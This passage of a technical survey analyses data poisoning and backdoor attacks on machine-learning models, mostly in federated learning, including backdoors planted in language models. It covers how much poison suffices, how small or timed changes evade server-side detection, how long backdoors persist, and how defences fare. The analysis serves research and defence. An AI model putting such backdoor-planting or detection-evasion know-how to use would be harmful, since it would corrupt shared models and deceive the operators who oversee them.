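In simple models, one poisoned example can be enough if the attacker can make it as extreme as they like. In Mei and Zhu's lake data, altering one year out of 101 flattened the trend. This is consistent with the lower bound for a chosen model. If the clean data favours the original model by 600, a single example is enough only if it can favour the target by at least 600. An outlier can do that in a straight-line fit with squared errors, but often can't in a model that limits its inputs, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

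One example may also be enough if the clean data contains almost nothing on the subject. In the memorising task that Wang and colleagues analysed, a fact that appears in only one training example disappears when the attacker alters that example. This achieves much less than a backdoor that works on any input with a trigger.

The language-model experiments do not support the claim that one poisoned example is generally enough to plant a backdoor. The smallest number that worked reliably in these experiments was 15 or fewer, for the larger adapter model, and Souly and colleagues' attack on pretraining failed with 100.

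### Why ruining accuracy is different

None of the language-model results shows that a fixed number of examples could lower a model's overall accuracy. Suppose an attacker wants a model to read sevens as ones and adds 250 sevens labeled as ones. If the clean data contains 5,000 sevens, there is one wrong label for every 20 correct labels. If it contains 500,000, there is one for every 2,000, and the poison has much less influence on the model. With a backdoor, the attacker adds 250 sevens that carry a strange mark. Neither dataset has a clean example that gives the correct label for a seven with that mark.

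In the lower bound, each clean, correctly labeled seven widens the gap in loss that the poison has to overcome. In the classic limit, the share of poisoned data that can be tolerated also depends on overall accuracy. An untargeted attacker should therefore expect to need more poisoned examples as the dataset grows, while someone planting a backdoor may need only a fixed number.

The theory allows exceptions. A few extreme examples can badly damage a model if nothing limits their influence, and the proofs don't cover the training of large neural networks. Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, so their experiments can't settle the matter.

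### Small changes to medical images

An attacker can also limit how much they change each example. *Minimal data poisoning attack in federated learning for medical image classification* applies this to models that several hospitals train together. Its attack uses attention maps to find the regions of an image that most influence the model's classification, then distorts those regions. Changing an irrelevant corner of a chest X-ray would add to the total amount of change but have little effect on the model.

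The researchers measure the budget by what they call the image distortion degree. The attack also monitors how visible the distortion is and adjusts its strength and amount to keep visibility low. They tested the attack on chest X-rays, microscope images of lymph-node tissue and photographs of skin lesions. They report that a distortion budget of 24% lowered test accuracy by 44.49% and that the attack was less visible than other attacks.

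The 24% refers to image distortion, not to the share of data poisoned or clients compromised, so it cannot be compared with 250 documents or 750 conversations. An attacker could slightly distort every image on every client and still have a low budget by this measure. The 44.49% accuracy loss is also ambiguous. From a starting accuracy of 90%, a loss of 44.49 percentage points would leave about 45.5%, while a relative loss of 44.49% would leave about 50%. Either would be severe for a diagnostic tool, and its operators would notice it if they tested the model on reliable images.

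### From one dataset to many clients

The medical-image attack is the only one in this section that its designers tested in federated learning. The theory and the language-model counts come from centralised training, in which one organisation trains a model on data it has collected. *SilentCall* also assumes that the attacker is that organisation. Such an attacker can use 3,000 poisoned examples as easily as 750, whereas a hostile client can't decide what the other clients train on.

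The number of poisoned examples that is enough in centralised training can carry over to federated learning only if those examples are used in training. Suppose 250 phones among ten million each hold one poisoned document, and the server selects 1,000 phones in each of 1,000 rounds. Only about a tenth of all phones would ever be selected, so the model would be trained on about 25 of the 250 documents.

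Poison that reaches the server must also keep its influence when the server combines the updates, and robust aggregation rules and norm bounding make this harder. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* similarly avoids comparing its own counts directly with federated results because federated attacks spread the poison over many clients.

The timing of the poison also matters. Souly and colleagues found that poison spread over many training steps worked better than poison concentrated in a few, and that later clean training weakened a backdoor. A hostile hospital that takes part in every round could keep renewing its backdoor until training ends. If the server selects a hostile phone only once, early on, the honest clients would have hundreds of rounds to undo its backdoor.

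## Does a smaller change make an attack harder to detect?

A smaller change is usually harder to detect because it resembles the normal differences between honest updates. But it also weakens the attack, and a server that compares clients or keeps records over many rounds can still find changes that look normal individually.

### Detection as a statistical test

Suppose the server gives every update a score, such as its distance from the average update, and flags those with unusually high scores. The scores of honest updates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. If the server accepts a false-alarm rate of 1% of honest updates, it sets its limit 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, at about 14.7.

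A hostile client's score varies in the same way, except that the poison raises it. If the poison adds $\delta$ standard deviations, the chance that the server flags the update is

$$\Phi(\delta - 2.33)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point $x$ standard deviations above its mean.

| Added to the score | In standard deviations | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
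| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 2 | 1 | 9% |
| 4 | 2 | 37% |
| 6 | 3 | 75% |
| 8 | 4 | 95% |

As an attacker shrinks the change, the chance of detection at first falls faster than the size of the change. Halving the change from three standard deviations to one and a half lowers the chance of detection from 75% to 20%. Further cuts help much less. Going from half a standard deviation to a quarter lowers the chance only from 3% to 2%, and it cannot fall below 1%, the chance that an honest client is flagged.

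*SoK* describes an attack at this lower limit, the mimic attack, in which hostile clients copy the update of one honest client. Their scores are therefore as normal as that client's. The harm is also limited, since the attack can only give that client too much weight and the others too little. A server could not detect the attack from the scores alone, but it would notice exact copies if it looked for duplicates.

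### Why varied data weakens the test

If honest clients hold more varied data, their scores might have a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, the server has to raise its limit to 19.3. It then has only a 20% chance of flagging the change that adds 6 to the score, down from 75%. Keeping the old limit would catch more attackers but also flag 12% of honest clients.

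*SoK* describes an attack that keeps the hostile update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The more the honest updates differ, the larger the hostile change can be.

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, tested eight defences, including their own, with data split evenly and unevenly among 20 clients. Four clients were hostile, and each poisoned 30% of its examples. These are some of the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over three kinds of backdoor attack:

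| Defence | How it works | Similar data | Varied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain averaging | 72.7% | 81.9% |
| AlignIns | Compares the directions and signs of updates | 0.3% | 60.7% |
| FoolsGold | Penalises clients whose updates are too alike | 0.5% | 25.9% |
| FLAME | Groups updates, limits their size and adds noise | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| FedSurrogate | Compares updates on a few chosen layers | 0.4% | 1.8% |

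In one test with varied data, AlignIns flagged 34% of hostile clients and 40% of honest ones, which is worse than choosing at random. FLAME kept the backdoors out but flagged about a third of honest clients, and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs was 83.3%, compared with 90.1% under plain averaging.

CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, is an exception, because AlignIns worked almost equally well there whether clients had similar or varied data. Abacha and colleagues suggest that the honest updates pointed in so many directions that the hostile ones, which were much alike, became easier to isolate. Variety among honest clients can therefore make a group of hostile updates easier to detect, even when it would hide a single one.

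### More flipped labels, more rejections

Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the trade-off between harm and detection for data poisoning. They had hostile clients train on FEMNIST characters with false labels and varied the number of examples. More examples produced a larger update and increased the model's loss. Under plain averaging, this has no downside for the attacker.

Smaller attacks were more likely to get past Multi-Krum, which keeps only updates that lie close to others. The average honest client held about 24 examples. When the malicious clients each used around ten examples with flipped labels, Multi-Krum accepted most of their updates. When they each used slightly more than 24, it discarded most of them.

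The trade-off did not appear under the trimmed mean, where more flipped data moved the aggregate farther from its honest value, as it did under plain averaging. The trimmed mean does not reject whole updates, so a client that sends an extreme one still has some influence through the values left after trimming. Norm bounding does not reject updates either, and Shejwalkar and colleagues used large amounts of flipped data against it too. A data poisoner therefore has good reason to use less poisoned data if the server rejects suspicious updates, but much less reason if the server only limits their effect.

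In *FAROS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two model-poisoning backdoor attacks, one that enlarges its update and one that penalises distance from the current shared model. On CIFAR-10, switching from plain averaging to Multi-Krum cut the first attack's success rate from 65% to 3% but raised the second's from 14% to 27%. The second rate probably rose because Multi-Krum averages fewer updates and so gives more weight to any hostile one it accepts.

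On handwritten digits, however, Multi-Krum reduced the success of both attacks, from 96% to 36% for the enlarged update and from 53% to 14% for the restrained one. Restraint weakened the attack on both datasets without a defence, and helped it against Multi-Krum on only one of them. The exact figures are uncertain, since the paper's text gives 47% where its table gives 27%.

### Changing only a few parameters

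An attacker can also change only a few parameters. This helps the attack avoid detection if the server evaluates the update as a whole, because the unchanged parameters make the overall update look more normal.

Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, and each entry in an honest update varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The server scores an update by adding up the squared deviations of all its entries from their averages. Honest scores average 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141. An attacker who shifts 50 entries by 2 each adds about 50 × 2² = 200 to the score, or 1.4 standard deviations. If the server sets its threshold to flag 1% of honest updates, it flags the attacker's update about 18% of the time.

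If the server scored only those 50 entries, honest scores would average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The same 200 would equal 20 standard deviations, and the server would flag the update almost every time. The attacker's advantage therefore depends on the defender not knowing which entries to score.

Abacha and colleagues' defence tries to find the right place. In each round, it picks the five layers (groups of parameters that process data together) on which the clients' updates disagree most about direction, and compares clients on those layers. The researchers tested it against an attack that poisons only the layers that matter most to the backdoor:

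| Dataset | Attack | Hostile clients flagged | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary backdoor | 99.8% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Few layers | 95.5% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary backdoor | 99.3% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Few layers | 99.8% | 1.8% |

Confining the poison made detection somewhat harder on CIFAR-10 and no harder on CIFAR-100. The backdoor worked on at most about 1% of triggered inputs in both cases.

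A defence can fail if it checks the wrong parameters. FedGrad, an older defence, compares only the last layer of each update. On CIFAR-10, it flagged every hostile client in an ordinary backdoor attack, but also 72% of the honest ones. Against Neurotoxin, an attack that puts the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change, it flagged 1% of hostile clients and 98% of honest ones.

### The minimal model replacement attack

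*Federated Learning Minimal Model Replacement Attack Using Optimal Transport* describes an attack designed to replace as few of the model's neurons as possible with neurons from a poisoned model. Two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, so the attack must first match the neurons that correspond. It does this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible.

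According to the abstract, the attack lowered the shared model's accuracy by about 35% with a "total attack budget" of 0.54%, and was less visible than other attacks. The abstract does not define the budget, but because the attack replaces neurons, 0.54% is probably the share of the model that the attacker replaced, rather than the share of clients or data.

As with the medical-image attack, it is unclear whether the accuracy loss is relative or in percentage points. Either loss would be obvious to an operator who tested the model, so the attack could stay hidden only in that the server might not know which updates caused the loss.

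The accuracy loss is the easiest of the paper's claims for an outsider to check. The researchers used three public datasets (traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and handwritten characters), so anyone with the attack's exact settings could repeat the experiments. The claim of low visibility is harder to check because it depends on how they measured visibility and which attacks they chose for comparison. The claim that the attack is minimal is harder still. The paper also concludes that its method matches an attacker's viewpoint better than other methods do, but experiments on image datasets can't establish that.

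Timing also complicates the link between budget and detection. Most model poisoning attacks send a fixed number of malicious updates in every round. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods* that an attacker who varies the number during training does more damage and is harder for defences to stop. They conclude that the usual trade-off between impact and budget is "not fundamental". An attacker may therefore achieve both effects by timing malicious updates better, without making each change smaller.

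### A hundred hostile clients in a million

Compromising fewer clients makes each flag weaker evidence that a client is hostile, although it does not change the chance that the simple test above flags any one hostile client. Suppose 100 of one million clients are hostile, and the server tests every client once with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags about 10,000 honest clients. Even if it also flags all 100 hostile ones, they make up only about 1% of the flagged clients. If each hostile client has a 3% chance of detection, the server flags about three of them, along with the roughly 10,000 honest ones.

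The server could lower its false-alarm rate to 0.01%, flagging only about 100 honest clients, by raising its limit to 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. But it would then flag a change of three standard deviations only 24% of the time, so 76 of the 100 hostile clients would get through.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the server does with a flagged client. If it only leaves the update out of one round, it loses 1% of honest updates. That should reduce accuracy only slightly, unless the flagged clients share unusual data, like the hospitals that mostly treat children. An operator that bans flagged clients or accuses their owners will be wrong at least 99 times out of 100.

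Recent defences report good results at poisoning rates that are low only by the standards of the research literature. Abacha and colleagues say their defence should handle low poisoning ratios, but the lowest share of hostile clients they tested was 10%, or two out of 20. The backdoor's success rate stayed below 1.6% at hostile shares from 10% to 35%, then rose to 15% at 40% and 75% at 45%. They also tested up to 100 clients, but kept the hostile share at 20%.

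In the main CIFAR-10 test, with four hostile clients out of 20, the defence flagged 99.8% of hostile clients and 9.1% of honest ones, so about 73% of its flags were correct. If those rates held with 100 hostile clients in a million, about one flag in 900 would be correct.

When few clients are hostile, the damage they do is easier to limit, though they are harder to identify. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2023) observe in *G2uardFL* that defences which limit the influence of updates, without trying to identify hostile clients, mostly work when fewer than 10% of clients are hostile.

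### Patterns across clients and rounds

An attacker who needs a fixed total influence can't minimise both the number of clients and the size of each change. Suppose the attacker needs changes that add up to 30 standard deviations, and the server discards every update it flags. If 60 clients contribute half a standard deviation each, the server discards about two updates, and nearly all of the influence remains. If ten clients contribute three each, it discards seven or eight, and about a quarter of the influence remains. If a single client contributes all 30, the server will almost certainly discard its update.

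Small changes can also add up to strong evidence if the same client repeats them. Suppose a hostile hospital raises its score by half a standard deviation in each of 36 rounds, and the rest of its score varies randomly between rounds. The average of 36 scores varies only a sixth as much as a single score, so the hospital's average is three of its own standard deviations too high. The chance of detection rises from 3% to 75%. The server can't average scores this way for a phone that takes part only once.

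This calculation is too favourable to the defender if honest clients differ in lasting ways. A children's hospital, for example, sends unusual updates in every round, and averaging over rounds does not make its updates look more typical. If half of the variance in honest scores comes from lasting differences, the server will detect the hostile hospital only about 5% of the time, however many rounds it waits.

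Abacha and colleagues' defence keeps a running average of each client's score. The researchers tested it against two attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence, both of which make hostile updates point in nearly the same direction as honest ones. The defence still flagged at least 99.8% of the hostile clients, and the backdoors worked on fewer than 3% of triggered inputs. The researchers attribute this to the running average, but they don't report results for these attacks without it, so other parts of the defence may have contributed. All 20 clients also took part in all 100 rounds, which gave the server far more evidence about each client than it would have about a phone that joins only some rounds.

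Hostile clients can also reveal themselves by being too similar. Yu and colleagues point out that if several of them keep their updates within the same size limit, those updates may be almost exactly equal in size, while honest ones vary. The group then looks abnormal even though each client looks normal alone. Their defence measures similarity between clients in three ways, one of which is update size, and keeps a score for each client from round to round. A lone attacker leaves no such pattern, so compromising fewer clients does help to avoid this kind of detection.

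Hu and colleagues treat an unusually small spread across the whole group of updates as a possible sign of a stealthy attack, and their defence responds by magnifying the differences between updates. The evidence for this idea is weak. When they added only this component to an earlier defence, the success rate of one backdoor attack rose from 6.0% to 8.2%. It fell below 6.0% only when they also added a second component, which compares updates with the average of a trusted group. Honest updates can also be close together because clients hold similar data.

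### When the server sees only the sum

If the server uses secure aggregation or a similar protocol, it can check only the combined result, so none of these tests works on individual updates. *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024) points out this weakness.

Suppose 100 clients send values for one parameter, and the server sees only their sum, which it can compare with the sum expected from honest clients. If the values vary independently, the sum has ten times the standard deviation of a single value. A hostile client that shifts its value by three standard deviations therefore moves the sum by only 0.3 of the sum's standard deviation. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the server would detect this shift about 2% of the time, compared with 75% if it could see the client's individual value. A shift of 50 standard deviations would move the sum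 by five of the sum's standard deviations. The server would almost certainly detect that, but the sum would not show which client was responsible.

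## How does the amount contributed affect the chance of success?

A larger contribution makes a model more likely to learn the poison, but it can also make the server more likely to reject the contribution. For an attack to succeed, the poison must first enter training, which in federated learning means that the server selects a client carrying it. The server must then not exclude the poison, and the model must learn it. Finally, the poison must survive later training, because the attacker usually cares about the model that people end up using.

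The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, where each one assumes that the earlier steps went well:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{enters}) \times P(\text{not excluded}) \times P(\text{learned}) \times P(\text{survives})$$

An attack with a 90% chance at each of the first three steps and a 30% chance at the last works about 22% of the time. Perfecting the first three would raise that only to 30%. Adding clients and changing more within each client affect the steps differently:

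| Step | More compromised clients | More change in each client |
|---|---|---|
| Enters training | Helps | Little effect |
| Not excluded | Can help or hurt | Hurts if the server rejects unusual updates |
| Learned | Helps | Helps, up to a point |
| Survives | Helps, because later clients can renew the poison | Little direct evidence |

### How often the server selects a hostile client

Suppose a share $f$ of all clients is compromised and the server selects $n$ clients at random for each round. Each selected client is honest with probability $1-f$, so all $n$ are honest with probability $(1-f)^n$. The chance that a round includes at least one compromised client is therefore

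$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

With 50 clients per round, this gives:

| Compromised client rate | Chance per round | Expected rounds out of 1,000 | Average wait for the first | Hostile updates out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5 | 200 rounds | 5 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 49 | 20 rounds | 50 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 395 | 2.5 rounds | 500 |

The wait varies a lot. At 0.01%, there is a 37% chance that the first 200 rounds pass without a single hostile client.

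The formula treats each selection as independent. A real server does not pick the same client twice in one round, so the number of compromised clients selected follows a hypergeometric distribution, as Sun and colleagues note. This changes the result only slightly. With ten compromised clients among 1,000, the exact chance is 40.3%, while the formula gives 39.5%.

Many experiments avoid this randomness by having one hostile client appear at fixed intervals. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) argues that this makes results less variable and easier to compare. Sun and colleagues compared the two arrangements with 30 clients per round and found that the fixed schedule made the attack slightly more effective. When 3.3% of clients were hostile, the fixed schedule put one in every round. By the formula, random selection puts at least one in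 only about two thirds of rounds, though some rounds have several. Under both arrangements, the backdoor worked much less well when only 0.33% of clients were hostile.

### Selecting more clients per round

The expected hostile share of a round is $nf/n = f$, whatever $n$ is, but the share varies more between rounds when $n$ is small. Its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}$$

If 1% of clients are hostile, the attacker appears rarely but with a lot of weight in small rounds, and constantly but with little weight in large ones:

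| Clients per round | Rounds with a hostile client | Average hostile share in those rounds | Standard deviation of the share, over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5% | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 39.5% | 2.5% | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 1.0% | 0.3 points |

Rounds with few clients help an attacker most when the server uses a rule that fails once hostile clients form a majority. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) starts from the extreme case of one client per round. A hostile client selected for a round then controls it completely. If a fraction $f$ of clients is hostile, the chance of selecting none of them in $T$ rounds is $(1-f)^T$. With 1% of clients hostile, that chance is less than 1% over 500 rounds.

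With ten clients per round and 20% of all clients hostile, the attacker has a majority in about 0.6% of rounds, or three rounds out of 500. With 50 per round, this almost never happens. Allouah and colleagues derive a number of clients per round that is enough to avoid a hostile majority in all $T$ rounds with probability $p$. Their formula simplifies to

$$n \ge \frac{2\,\ln\!\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{\ln\!\big(1/(4f(1-f))\big)} + 2$$

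For 500 rounds and a probability of 99%, the server needs 10 clients per round if 1% are hostile, 26 if 10% are and 57 if 20% are. The formula is cautious. In an experiment with 30 hostile clients among 150, training failed when the server selected fewer than 30 per round, about half the number the formula recommends. Systems that select 50 or more phones per round are safe from selecting too many hostile ones by chance, at any share of clients that a realistic attacker could control.

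### Why the best amount can lie in the middle

A toy model shows how the second and third steps pull against each other. Suppose an attacker contributes $k$ poisoned examples. The model learns the backdoor with probability $1 - e^{-k/100}$, and the poison escapes notice with probability $e^{-k/1000}$. The chance of success is then

$$S(k) = \left(1 - e^{-k/100}\right) e^{-k/1000}$$

| Poisoned examples | Learned | Escapes notice | Success |
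|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 95% | 37% |
| 240 | 91% | 79% | 72% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 37% | 37% |

The attacker does as badly with 1,000 examples as with 50, for opposite reasons. The chance of success peaks at $100 \ln 11$, or about 240 examples. An attack with anywhere from 150 to 400 examples succeeds at least 65% of the time, so the attacker does not need to know the best amount exactly.

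The best amount to contribute depends on how likely the server is to notice each poisoned example. If the server were ten times as likely to notice each one, so that the poison escaped with probability $e^{-k/100}$, the best amount would fall to 69 examples and the best chance of success to 25%. If it were a tenth as likely, the best amount would be about 460 examples and the chance of success would reach 95%.

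This model uses invented numbers and strong assumptions. It treats learning and escaping notice as independent, and it leaves out selection and survival. It also assumes that each example has the same small chance of exposing the attack, and that one discovery ends it. The learning curve is probably too gradual, since the results of experiments on language models look more like a threshold. If a backdoor needed at least 250 examples, the best number to contribute would be just over 250. If a server limits the influence of unusual updates without rejecting them, the chance of success may have no peak.

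Too large a contribution can also make an attack fail without any defence, by disrupting training. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) varied the learning rate that hostile clients used. When hostile clients running DarkFed, an attack that trains on substitute data, used a far higher rate than the honest clients, training became unstable. The model's accuracy on ordinary inputs fell to 10%, no better than guessing, and the backdoor's success rate also fell sharply.

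### Few clients changed heavily, or many changed lightly?

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how the two senses of minimality trade off. In federated instruction tuning, clients jointly fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. Some clients in this study unknowingly train on poisoned examples from public or crowdsourced data, but none is hostile.

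Ten clients trained small adapters for two seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, on trivia questions for 100 rounds. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a rare group of letters such as "cf".

When every client had some poisoned data, a poison ratio of 2% produced a success rate above 70%, and the success rate levelled off near 95% at ratios of 6% or more. With the ratio fixed at 10%, raising the number of affected clients from one to four increased the success rate from under 1% to over 60%. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed little.

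It matters whether that 10% is a share of each affected client's data or of all the data. If it were a share of all the data, one affected client out of ten would have to hold nothing but poison, and four would hold 25% each. The total amount of poison would then be constant, and spreading it out would account for the whole improvement. The paper gives no formula, but it uses the heading "Poisoning Ratio per Client", so the other reading is more likely. If the clients hold equal amounts of data, the results are then:

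| Affected clients | Poison ratio in each | Share of all data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | Over 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | Over 70% |
| 10 of 10 | 6% | 6% | About 95% |

On this reading, going from one client to four also quadrupled the amount of poison, so the improvement may not be due to the number of clients. The better evidence for spreading the poison across clients is that poisoning 2% of the data across ten clients worked at least about as well as poisoning 4% across four. The paper's text gives only rounded figures, so the difference between "over 60%" and "over 70%" could be small.

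Zhao and colleagues also measured the lowest poison ratio that reached a 60% success rate, in steps of one percentage point, and found that it fell as the number of affected clients rose. Their text does not give the individual values, but the results above show that the minimum was at most 10% with four clients and at most 2% with all ten. If the true minima are close to those limits, an attacker who reached all ten clients instead of four would need only a fifth of the poison ratio and half as much poison in total.

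Whether that exchange benefits the attacker depends on what they have to pay for. An attacker who has to buy or break into each phone would prefer four clients with more poison. One who posts doctored text online pays only for the text, not for the clients that collect it. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the cost of such poisoning at no more than $100.

Their explanation for why light poisoning works is that the poisoned parts of the updates all push in the same direction and add up. They measure this with a ratio. If $u$ is the combined update and $u_b$ is the part of it that points in the backdoor's direction, the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio is

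$$\frac{\lVert u_b \rVert^2}{\lVert u - u_b \rVert^2}$$

The ratio rose early in training, peaked, and then declined because clients that had already learned the backdoor had little left to change. The peak came earlier when more clients were affected, and it was highest when about half were. Beyond half, the measured ratio fell, which the researchers attribute to their measurement method rather than to a weaker backdoor. They estimate the backdoor's direction by comparing affected clients with clean ones, and too few clean ones remained for a good comparison.

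### Counting clients or counting poison

An attacker can control more clients and still have less effect. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) used ten clients with very different data to train a model to recognise sketches. In one attack, the hostile clients labelled all their circles as doughnuts. In one run, three hostile clients happened to hold 64% of all the circles, and the model mislabelled 12.6% of test circles. In another run, five hostile clients held 21% of the circles, and the model mislabelled 0.6%, the same as with no attack.

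Their backdoor attack did not need most of the relevant data. Each hostile client put a small white pattern on 20% of its sketches and labelled them as doughnuts:

| Hostile clients | Poisoned share of all data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 10 | 6.8% | 21.9% |
| 5 of 10 | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| 10 of 10 | 20.0% | 54.7% |

These rates are much lower than those for the language models. The clients here could adjust only the last layer of the model, so fewer parameters could encode a backdoor. The success rate was also still rising when training stopped after 50 rounds. Each figure comes from a single run.

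*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) suggests the opposite of the language-model results. It studies models that keep adapting to each client's data while in use. Raising the share of poisoned data within five hostile clients harmed honest clients more than adding hostile clients did. This comparison depends on how large each increase is, so it does not show that concentrating poison works better in general.

### What defences change

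Spreading the poison to more clients helps the attacker most when clean clients are no longer the majority. Zhao and colleagues tested three defences: Krum, FreqFed (which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates) and FoundationFL (which adds artificial updates before applying a robust rule). While fewer than half the clients had poison, Krum and FreqFed kept the attack's success rate close to zero, but with FoundationFL the rate rose gradually, as it did with no defence. Once more than half had poison, all three defences failed. In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues call existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, which overstates their results, since Krum and FreqFed worked as long as most clients were clean.

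*FedLAD* (2025) found a similar turning point with hostile clients that flip labels. All the existing defences it tested did much worse once more than half the clients were hostile. An attacker who has to take over devices could rarely corrupt half the clients in a large system, but one who poisons widely copied public data might.

A hostile minority can also spread its contribution over time. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, compared hostile clients that took part repeatedly for 300 rounds with hostile clients that took part in one round and greatly enlarged their updates. Both attackers controlled 10% of the clients. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for a fixed trigger:

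| Server's rule | Repeated participation | One round, enlarged updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Norm bounding | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

Under plain averaging, one large contribution worked better than repeated, smaller ones. The trimmed mean and norm bounding stopped the large contribution almost completely but did little against the smaller ones. The researchers attribute this to the low poisoning rate in the repeated attack, though its clients still poisoned 20 of every 64 examples. Krum was less effective against the large contribution than against the repeated ones. The enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum tended to choose one of them.

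Dividing a trigger among clients can make an attack less likely to succeed. In a distributed-trigger attack, each hostile client trains on only a fragment of the pattern, and the attacker later uses the whole pattern. Dao and colleagues found that this attack succeeded 38% of the time on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, compared with 58% when every hostile client used the whole trigger. On FEMNIST, the rates were 0.2% and 65%. The original work on this attack assumed that the server selects all the hostile clients together. When the server selects clients at random, different fragments reach the model in different rounds, and their effects do not build up in the same way.

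### After the attack stops

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (*Neurotoxin*, 2022) planted a backdoor in a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts, then let honest clients continue training. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. The Neurotoxin method, which plants the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change, kept the success rate above 50% for 67 rounds.

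Sun, Li and colleagues, in *FL-WBC*, explain the difference mathematically. In a simplified version with a single direction of change, let $e_t$ be the change that the attack has left in the model after $t$ steps of honest training. Then

$$e_t = (1 - \eta h)\, e_{t-1}$$

where $\eta$ is the clients' learning rate and $h$ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the honest clients' training error rises as the model moves in that direction. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $h = 1$, each step removes a tenth of the change, and 12% is left after 20 steps. With $h = 0.01$, 98% is left. If $h$ is zero, honest training never removes it.

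For a rare trigger, $h$ is probably small, because few honest clients hold examples that counteract it. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) planted backdoors for unusual inputs and found that they were weaker when honest clients held correctly labelled examples of such inputs.

Contributing for longer seems to make a backdoor last longer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one ordinary backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 17 rounds after an attack lasting 40 rounds. A backdoor with the same kind of trigger lasted 78 rounds after an attack lasting 80. The two attacks may have started at different points in training, so the comparison is rough. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which studies federated surveillance systems, reports that persistence depends on thresholds rather than rising linearly with the strength of the attack. Some of its backdoors stopped fading and settled at a success rate above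 zero.

An attacker can also succeed more often, without contributing more, by planning for later training. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) had hostile clients supply 100 of 20,000 updates, at random times in the first 500 rounds. By the end of training, an ordinary backdoor worked 20% of the time. The backdoor worked 60% of the time when the attacker simulated the honest clients' next few updates and chose changes that would withstand them.

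### Timing and training settings

If a backdoor fades within 11 rounds, the attacker needs the server to select a hostile client shortly before training ends. With 50 clients per round, the chance of selecting at least one in the last 11 rounds is 5% at a compromised client rate of 0.01%, 42% at 0.1% and over 99% at 1%. A single late selection would rarely be enough. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary method took at least 40 rounds of attack to reach 100% success on all triggers, with one hostile client among ten in each round. Among 50 clients, each hostile update would have a fifth as much weight.

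Researchers usually start their attacks when the model has almost finished learning, but most attackers could not choose that moment. The training settings at that stage can also favour the attack. In the published experiments on A3FL, an attack that keeps adjusting its trigger, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. Lachnit and Karame replaced the falling rate with a constant, higher one. This cut the time that the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% by up to 79%, but it also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by up to 9.7%.

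Other training settings also affected how well the model learned the backdoor and how long the backdoor lasted. When honest clients made 20 passes over their data per round instead of two, the attacker's highest success rate fell by 13 to 62 percentage points, depending on the attack. Stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, lowered the highest success rate by only 2 to 14 points during the attack but cut the backdoor's lifespan by 62% to 100%. In the study's regression, these settings accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in success and lifespan.

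Dao and colleagues found that a model learned a backdoor faster with a high server learning rate than with a low one, but also forgot it faster once the attack stopped.

Some reported lifespans are poor measures of how long poison survives. Dao and colleagues count how many rounds a backdoor's success rate stays above 50% after the attack. IBA, an attack that optimises its trigger, lasted for all 299 rounds they recorded on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging. But the optimised trigger already succeeded up to 60% of the time before any client had sent a poisoned update. Such a trigger could stay above 50% even if honest training had removed all the effects of the poison.

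## How can defenders raise the minimum that an attack needs?

Defenders of an open system can make poisoning harder, but they can rarely make it impossible. Some measures force an attacker to control more clients, and others force a larger change within each client. A few affect neither amount but make each client harder to acquire.

### Limits on each client

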